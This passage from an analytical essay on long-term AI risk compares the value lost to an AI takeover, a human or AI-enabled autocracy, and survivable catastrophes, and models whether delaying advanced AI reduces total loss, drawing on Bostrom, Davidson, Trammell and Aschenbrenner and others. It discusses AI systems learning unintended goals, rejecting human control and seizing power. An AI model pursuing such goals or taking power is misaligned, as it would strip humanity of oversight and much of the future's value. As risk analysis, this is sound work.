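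If there is a low limit on how much value is possible, a few billion people with good lives on Earth might be enough to preserve most of it, and sparing humanity would make an enormous difference. It would also matter enormously to everyone alive at the time. But sparing humans would take few of an AI's resources, so it could do so even if it cared about them only very slightly. Their survival would therefore be weak evidence that it was using the rest of the universe well.

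A takeover can also be worse than clean extinction. MacAskill and Trammell point out that an AI spreading worthless structures through space might displace aliens who would have made better use of it. Suppose a human future is worth 100 points, aliens would create 30 in the same region if humanity disappeared, and an AI civilization that kept them out would create 10. Clean extinction then loses 70 points and the AI takeover loses 90, so the takeover scores 129% on a scale where clean extinction is 100%.

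### How good would an AI-run future be?

Whether an AI-driven shift scores 20% or 100% depends on the AI's goals and whether anyone in its civilization has experiences that matter. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the pessimistic argument that human goals are hard to specify precisely, and that an AI with slightly different goals might still create a future of almost no value, because human values are fragile. For example, a civilization that pursued everything people care about except conscious experience might build beautiful cities with no one there to experience them. On this view, a misaligned AI's preferred future would be about as bad as an empty universe.

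In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson is more optimistic. He argues that humans and AI systems use similar high-level concepts, so an AI will probably care about things people can recognise, and that developers will try hard to train it to value good things. He was also impressed by how patient, honest and cooperative the AI systems of early 2025 seemed.

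He admits that later systems may be different. Companies were starting to train AI more on automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward success whether or not the AI is kind. This could produce a drive to make progress every minute, or a dislike of any sign that a task is running late. An AI with such drives might waste large parts of the future. He still expects it to create a lot of value, because its training would probably include some kindness and give it little reason to be cruel.

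Readers challenged this in comments on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One pointed out that AI systems often learn a different goal from the one their trainers intended. For instance, a system meant to find tumours in photographs might learn to look for the rulers that doctors place beside them. Another replied that this shows AI can learn the wrong goal, but not that it would learn one people couldn't understand, since finding rulers is an ordinary idea.

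The reply weakens the claim that AI goals will be alien, but doesn't show that they will be valuable. A universe full of rulers would be easy to understand and still worthless. Some evidence also counts against Davidson's claim about shared concepts. The same reader noted that when researchers replace part of an AI system with something that follows their plain-language description of that part, the system often stops working properly, so the description must be missing something.

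People who agree on an average value for AI civilizations may still be imagining different possibilities. An expected value of 10% could mean that every AI civilization would be a tenth as good as a human one. It could also mean that one in ten would be just as good and the rest would be worthless, perhaps because only some kinds of AI are conscious. Both give a score of 90%. But in the second case, learning which AI systems are conscious could greatly reduce the loss if developers then built only those.

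A small chance of an extremely good AI civilization could dominate the average. A 5% chance of one worth ten times the human alternative would add 50% of that alternative's value to the average, so the score could be no higher than 50% unless other outcomes were worse than nothing. But a human-run future could create the same kinds of minds, so the AI civilization would be ten times as good only if people who stayed in charge would mostly fail to create them.

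### Would a human ruler be better or worse than an AI?

In the table, the central score for an autocracy is half that for an AI takeover. Davidson leans towards the opposite ranking. He expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better, on average, than a randomly chosen person. Evolution often rewarded selfishness in people, and life still does, while developers can watch an AI's behaviour closely and try to reward only what is good.

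The comparison should be between the AI systems and the people that would seize power, who may differ from the average. Davidson considers the possibility that AI values vary more than human ones. Suppose ratings of both follow bell curves, with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 30 for AI, and an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 for humans. If only those rated below 30 would seize power, the AI systems that do so would have an average rating of 16 and the humans 26, so the AI rulers would be worse even though AI is better on average.

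Davidson doubts that a simple cut-off describes what would happen. Whether an AI seizes power depends mostly on whether it respects laws and accepts human control, and developers might fail to teach it that but still teach it to care about people. A human who seizes power is likely to be unusually self-obsessed, and people have a capacity for sadism and revenge that AI has less reason to share. Once in power, a human might have less need to be cruel. Davidson also thinks an AI would make fewer disastrous mistakes, though a human who took its advice could avoid them too.

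One reader found these arguments useful but still thought a human takeover would be better on average. Another argued that an AI takeover was much more likely to cause human extinction, since almost no competent people want extinction. A third replied that nobody has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler needed other people's cooperation, but if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with beings he preferred, he might have killed over 95% of humanity. The few people he spared might have had so little power that the result was morally similar to extinction.

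The second reader thought these outcomes were extremely different, because living people might eventually escape. The size of that difference depends on the chance of escape. If life under such a ruler were worth 5 and escape would restore a future worth 100, a 10% chance of escape would make the expected value 14.5 and the score 85.5%. At a 1% chance, as in the earlier narrow escape hatch case, the score would be 94%. Even a small chance of escape makes the human ruler better than a worthless AI civilization, which scores 100%. The human ruler is better than an AI civilization worth 10 only if the chance of escape is above about 5%.

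The two readers also disagreed about a dictator's reasons for keeping people alive. One thought most human desires beyond basic needs involve other people, whether for love or for obedience. The other expected AI companions to be funnier, kinder and more attractive than humans, so a dictator might come to prefer them. A dictator who wanted everyone to cower in fear would have a reason to keep people alive, but not to treat them well.

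People who work on alignment may need a narrower comparison than either average. One reader suggested comparing worlds where developers barely fail to align AI with worlds where they barely succeed. An almost-aligned AI would be more likely to keep some human values, so the takeovers that extra work could prevent may be less bad than the average takeover.

A human who takes power in an AI-enabled coup might not keep it for long. Forethought's report *AI-enabled coups* warns that the leader might unknowingly rely on misaligned AI systems, which could later seize power. A commenter on the report thought this likely, because a coup leader has to trust the AI and cannot easily use other people to supervise it.

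The choice of baseline could decide whether a coup makes the future worse at all. Suppose that without a coup there is a 50% chance of an AI takeover that leaves a future worth 10, and that otherwise the future is worth 100. The expected value is then 55. The autocracy in the central case is also worth 55, so a coup that removed all risk of AI takeover would score 0%. If AI instead took power from the dictator in one case out of five, the expected value would fall to 46, a loss of 16%. Measured against a future worth 100, with no risk of AI takeover, the same coup would score 54%.

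## Does counting lasting damage change how AI risk is traded against other risks?

Building advanced AI sooner leaves less time for safety research, so an AI takeover becomes more likely. But an AI that people control could help them avoid wars, stop pandemics and counter new weapons, so building it sooner may also shorten the time they face those dangers without its help.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares this trade-off to the one facing a patient with severe heart disease. Each day without surgery adds a small risk of death, while the operation carries a much larger risk, but only once. *State risk* is the danger of staying in a vulnerable condition, and *transition risk* is the danger of getting out of it. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), delaying superintelligence tends to lower total existential risk if AI risk is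 high relative to all other risks combined, and to raise it if AI risk is relatively low.

The case for speed assumes that AI would make the world safer. Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, lists 18 premises that people may need if they think reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable because aligned AI would end the present dangerous period. One is that AI could solve the other existential risks and keep them solved. AI might instead speed up dangerous work such as bioengineering. Bernard includes non-AI risks only if they threaten humanity's existence or potential, because the world could still contain enormous value after a lesser disaster. It could, but a disaster that permanently removes a fifth of the future's value also belongs in the comparison.

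### A worked comparison

Suppose people can build advanced AI now or wait about ten years. The table uses invented numbers and treats an AI takeover as a total loss.

| Source of loss | Build early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 4% | 3% |
| Extinction from other causes | 0% | 0.5% |
| **Total losses only** | **4%** | **3.5%** |
| AI autocracy (5% chance, loses 40%) | 2% | 2% |
| Survived non-AI catastrophe (10% chance, loses 20%) | 0% | 2% |
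| **All losses** | **6%** | **7.5%** |

Waiting is better by half a percentage point if only takeover and extinction count, but building early is better by one and a half points if lasting damage is included. The difference comes from the catastrophe that civilization survives, because only waiting carries that risk. The autocracy doesn't affect the choice because it adds 2% to both options.

The break-even point is an average loss of 5% of the future from the survived catastrophe. A 10% chance of losing 5% is an expected loss of half a percentage point, which exactly cancels the advantage of waiting. If the average loss is smaller, waiting is still better.

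The table adds small probabilities. Multiplying the fractions that survive each danger gives losses of 5.9% and 7.3%, so adding them instead makes little difference here.

Sandberg's estimate is above the break-even point for a full-scale nuclear war (7%) and below it for a sudden 10% cut in food output (0.03%). Both figures include some chance of extinction, which the table lists separately. Waiting could therefore be a mistake if it mainly adds exposure to nuclear war, even if it would not be when it mainly adds exposure to food shocks.

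The length of the wait matters too. A 10% chance of a survived catastrophe over ten years is roughly 1% a year. If one well-timed year of safety work could achieve the same reduction in takeover risk, waiting would add only 0.05% to the expected loss from extinction and 0.2% from survived catastrophes. The total expected loss from waiting would then be 5.25%, less than the 6% from building early.

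### When haste makes an autocracy more likely

The autocracy cancelled out because it was assumed to be equally likely whether AI was built early or later. That may be wrong, because a government racing against a rival might put AI in charge of its weapons before anyone had checked whom the AI would obey. If haste raised the chance of an AI autocracy from 5% to 10%, the expected loss would be 8% from building early and 7.5% from waiting, so waiting would be better again. The two options are equally good when haste raises the chance to 8.75%.

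Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study how the speed of technological progress affects total risk. If the danger each year depends only on the level of technology, faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. It therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe, unless catastrophe is inevitable anyway. But if progress itself is dangerous, the result depends on how quickly the danger grows with speed. In one version of their model, the yearly danger is proportional to

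(speed of progress)^ζ

where ζ is the Greek letter zeta. Doubling the speed halves the time it takes to reach a given level of technology. If ζ is 1, the yearly danger also doubles, so the total doesn't change. If ζ is 2, the yearly danger quadruples and the total doubles. If ζ is 0.5, the total falls by about 29%.

In the model, a catastrophe is extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, so an autocracy that removes 40% of the future doesn't count as one. The same reasoning could still apply to such an autocracy. Laws and oversight take time to build, so halving the time available might more than double the yearly chance of a coup.

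In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero, because stopping progress leaves people exposed to the dangerous technologies they already have. This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it doesn't show that AI should go faster. According to the 2024 version, speeding up some technologies without others can increase the total risk.

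Waiting could also lead to an autocracy. Bostrom notes that enforcing a pause might require a strong control apparatus that pushes the future toward totalitarianism. If the pause exempted national security, AI work might move to the military, with less democratic oversight and perhaps a greater risk of a coup. If these effects raised the chance of autocracy to 10% for waiting as well, the expected loss from waiting would be 9.5%, and building early would again be better.

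The size of this risk depends on how people pause AI development. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead for extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But leads are short, so this pause may last only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer but brings more risk of militarisation and coups. An international ban could prevent work from moving to another country, but only with tight global enforcement, which carries a risk of totalitarianism.

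Some ways of gaining time could cause the very catastrophe that makes waiting risky. *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, an EA Forum post, gives the example of sabotaging a rival's AGI project, which might allow more time for safety work but also make war more likely.

### Would AI be safer or more dangerous after a catastrophe?

The table assumes that a survived catastrophe has no effect on the risk from AI that people build later. In the GiveWell post, Beckstead expected such a catastrophe to raise that risk, because the people building the AI might be less capable and live in a more violent world.

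This effect alone could decide the comparison. Suppose the catastrophe raised the chance of a later takeover from 3% to 8%. A 10% chance of the catastrophe would then add half a percentage point to the overall chance of takeover, which is again the break-even amount. Even if population, farming and industry all recovered fully, the catastrophe would still have removed about 5% of the future's expected value.

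Mindermann argues, on the other side, that a setback gives people time to mature. This makes little difference in the table. Takeover has a 3% chance there, so even perfect wisdom after a catastrophe could save at most 3 percentage points of the future's value, far less than the 20% the catastrophe removes.

People who think takeover is much more likely can reasonably give the argument more weight. Suppose a catastrophe makes the future 20% worse but halves the risk of takeover. If the risk was originally one in three, the catastrophe raises the chance of avoiding takeover from two thirds to five sixths. The expected value stays the same, since 80% of five sixths is two thirds. If the risk was originally higher than one in three, the catastrophe improves the expected future, leaving aside the people it kills.

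Halving the risk is a generous assumption. Beckstead thought it was very hard to prepare for advanced AI decades ahead, because people don't yet know what work will be needed or what others will leave undone. He expected much of the preparation to become easier as the technology approached. The character of the people and institutions in charge would matter whatever form AI took, so damage to them could outweigh the benefit of the extra time.

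Bostrom's account of safety research supports the first part of this argument. He expects the fastest progress just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then test that system and use it in the research. If he is right, an extra century before that point might advance safety research less than a few months after it. But his account concerns technical research, and society might still use the century to build better laws and governments.

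A setback could also bring back older dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but people would largely have to live through the last century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards again. Wisdom gained during the delay would have to outweigh this added risk.

Beckstead's argument is weaker if institutions recover well. The EA Forum post on democracy after collapse finds that democracy rarely emerged independently in history, but that if more than a few dozen independent states survived a collapse, at least one would probably develop some democratic elements. Overall, it concludes that values would probably be about as good as before. That would put the average lasting loss near zero and favour waiting in the worked comparison. But one partly democratic state among dozens would do little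 to make AI safer if a dictatorship built it first.

### What models of AI timing leave out

Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, asks when humanity should deploy a superintelligent system if waiting makes the system safer but exposes people to other extinction risks. In the main example, AI risk falls by 10% a year and other causes carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction. If the AI risk is now 5%, another year of safety work removes about half a percentage point, so waiting is worth it. At 0.5%, another year removes only 0.05 points and costs about 0.1. The two effects balance when the AI risk is roughly

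b / (b + s)

where b is the yearly background risk and s is the yearly rate of safety progress. In the example, this is about 1%.

Binder acknowledges in a footnote that the model does not include the possibility that some successful outcomes are much better than others. A disaster that humanity survives therefore counts as no loss in the model, even if it permanently worsens the future.

The model extends easily to lasting damage. Suppose there is also a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and makes the rest of the future 20% worse. This adds an expected loss of 0.2% a year, so b rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, and the AI risk worth accepting rises to about 3%. The model must also count lasting damage from AI. If the expected loss is 2% from takeover and another 2% from an AI autocracy, the total of 4% is above that threshold, so waiting is still better as long as both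 losses fall by 10% a year. If waiting doesn't make an autocracy less likely, that 2% has almost no effect on the best time to deploy.

Bostrom's 2026 paper gives very different answers because it considers only people who are alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If the choice is between launching immediately and never launching, the launch increases life expectancy when

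(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that the AI kills everyone. This is true for any x below about 97%.

If people can choose when to launch, the best time depends on how quickly AI becomes safer. The table applies Bostrom's basic formula to an initial extinction risk of 50%.

| Fall in AI risk per year | Best time to launch |
|---|---|
| 1% | Immediately |
| 10% | After about 9 years |
| 90% | After about 1.7 years |

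Waiting achieves little if safety improves very slowly, and people keep dying in the meantime. If safety improves very quickly, only a short wait is needed. Later versions of Bostrom's model add discounting, risk aversion and better lives after AGI, but most of the recommended delays remain modest.

He also models safety progress in stages. It is fastest in the first weeks or months after AGI becomes possible, then fairly fast for about another year. In many of these scenarios, the best choice is to reach AGI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. In a version with safety tests, developers launch earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

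Bostrom's paper omits most lasting damage. He defines the probability of doom as the chance of human extinction, or more generally as the expected fraction of people killed. An AI that took all power but killed nobody would add nothing to this probability, although the central case in the previous section scored such a takeover at 85.5%. Bostrom says the highest tolerable chance of a misaligned superintelligence could plausibly be 100% on his assumptions, because such a system might not kill everyone.

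His model does include a weight for the quality of life after AGI, which could represent a bad regime. But if life under the regime were 40% worse than life today, the cut-off for launching immediately would fall only from 97% to about 95%, because people would still gain so many years of life. The model would leave out the regime's effect on later generations.

The table shows how the extended model's disaster, which has a 1% chance of happening each year, changes the amount of AI risk worth accepting under each approach. The figures are for a case where AI risk falls by 10% a year and successful AI would prevent the disaster.

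| What counts | Yearly background loss, without → with the disaster | AI risk worth accepting, without → with the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | 0.1% → 0.1% | 1% → 1% |
| Extinction and lasting damage | 0.1% → 0.3% | 1% → 3% |
| Lives of people alive today | 2.5% → 2.6% | 19% → 19% |

In the last row, ordinary deaths make up almost all of the background loss, so it hardly matters whether civilization would recover from the disaster. The acceptable risk is high because existing people might be saved from ageing and disease. It is not an estimate of what would be best for the long-run future.

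Bostrom says his paper leaves out this impersonal perspective, which also counts people who may exist later. In the online version, he adds that he might never do the analysis he had planned from that perspective. He mentions totalitarianism and longer exposure to other dangers as possible harms of a pause, but doesn't quantify them.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) also leaves out non-AI catastrophes that civilization survives. Its model counts only irreversible loss of human control as a catastrophe, and measures the harm from delay by lost services to customers and the lead over a rival. In one policy, a lab spends a year on safety research and then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so following that path takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the lab uses the rest for safety. The chance of catastrophe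 under this policy is about 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. If the full-speed risk were 5% and the same policy reduced it in proportion, about 0.3% would remain, so the year's delay would lower the risk by 4.7 percentage points. With a 1% yearly chance of a non-AI catastrophe that removes 20% of the future, the expected lasting damage over that year would be 0.2 points. Even if the catastrophe removed the whole future, the expected loss would be one point, so waiting would still be better unless the pause did much more damage in some other way.
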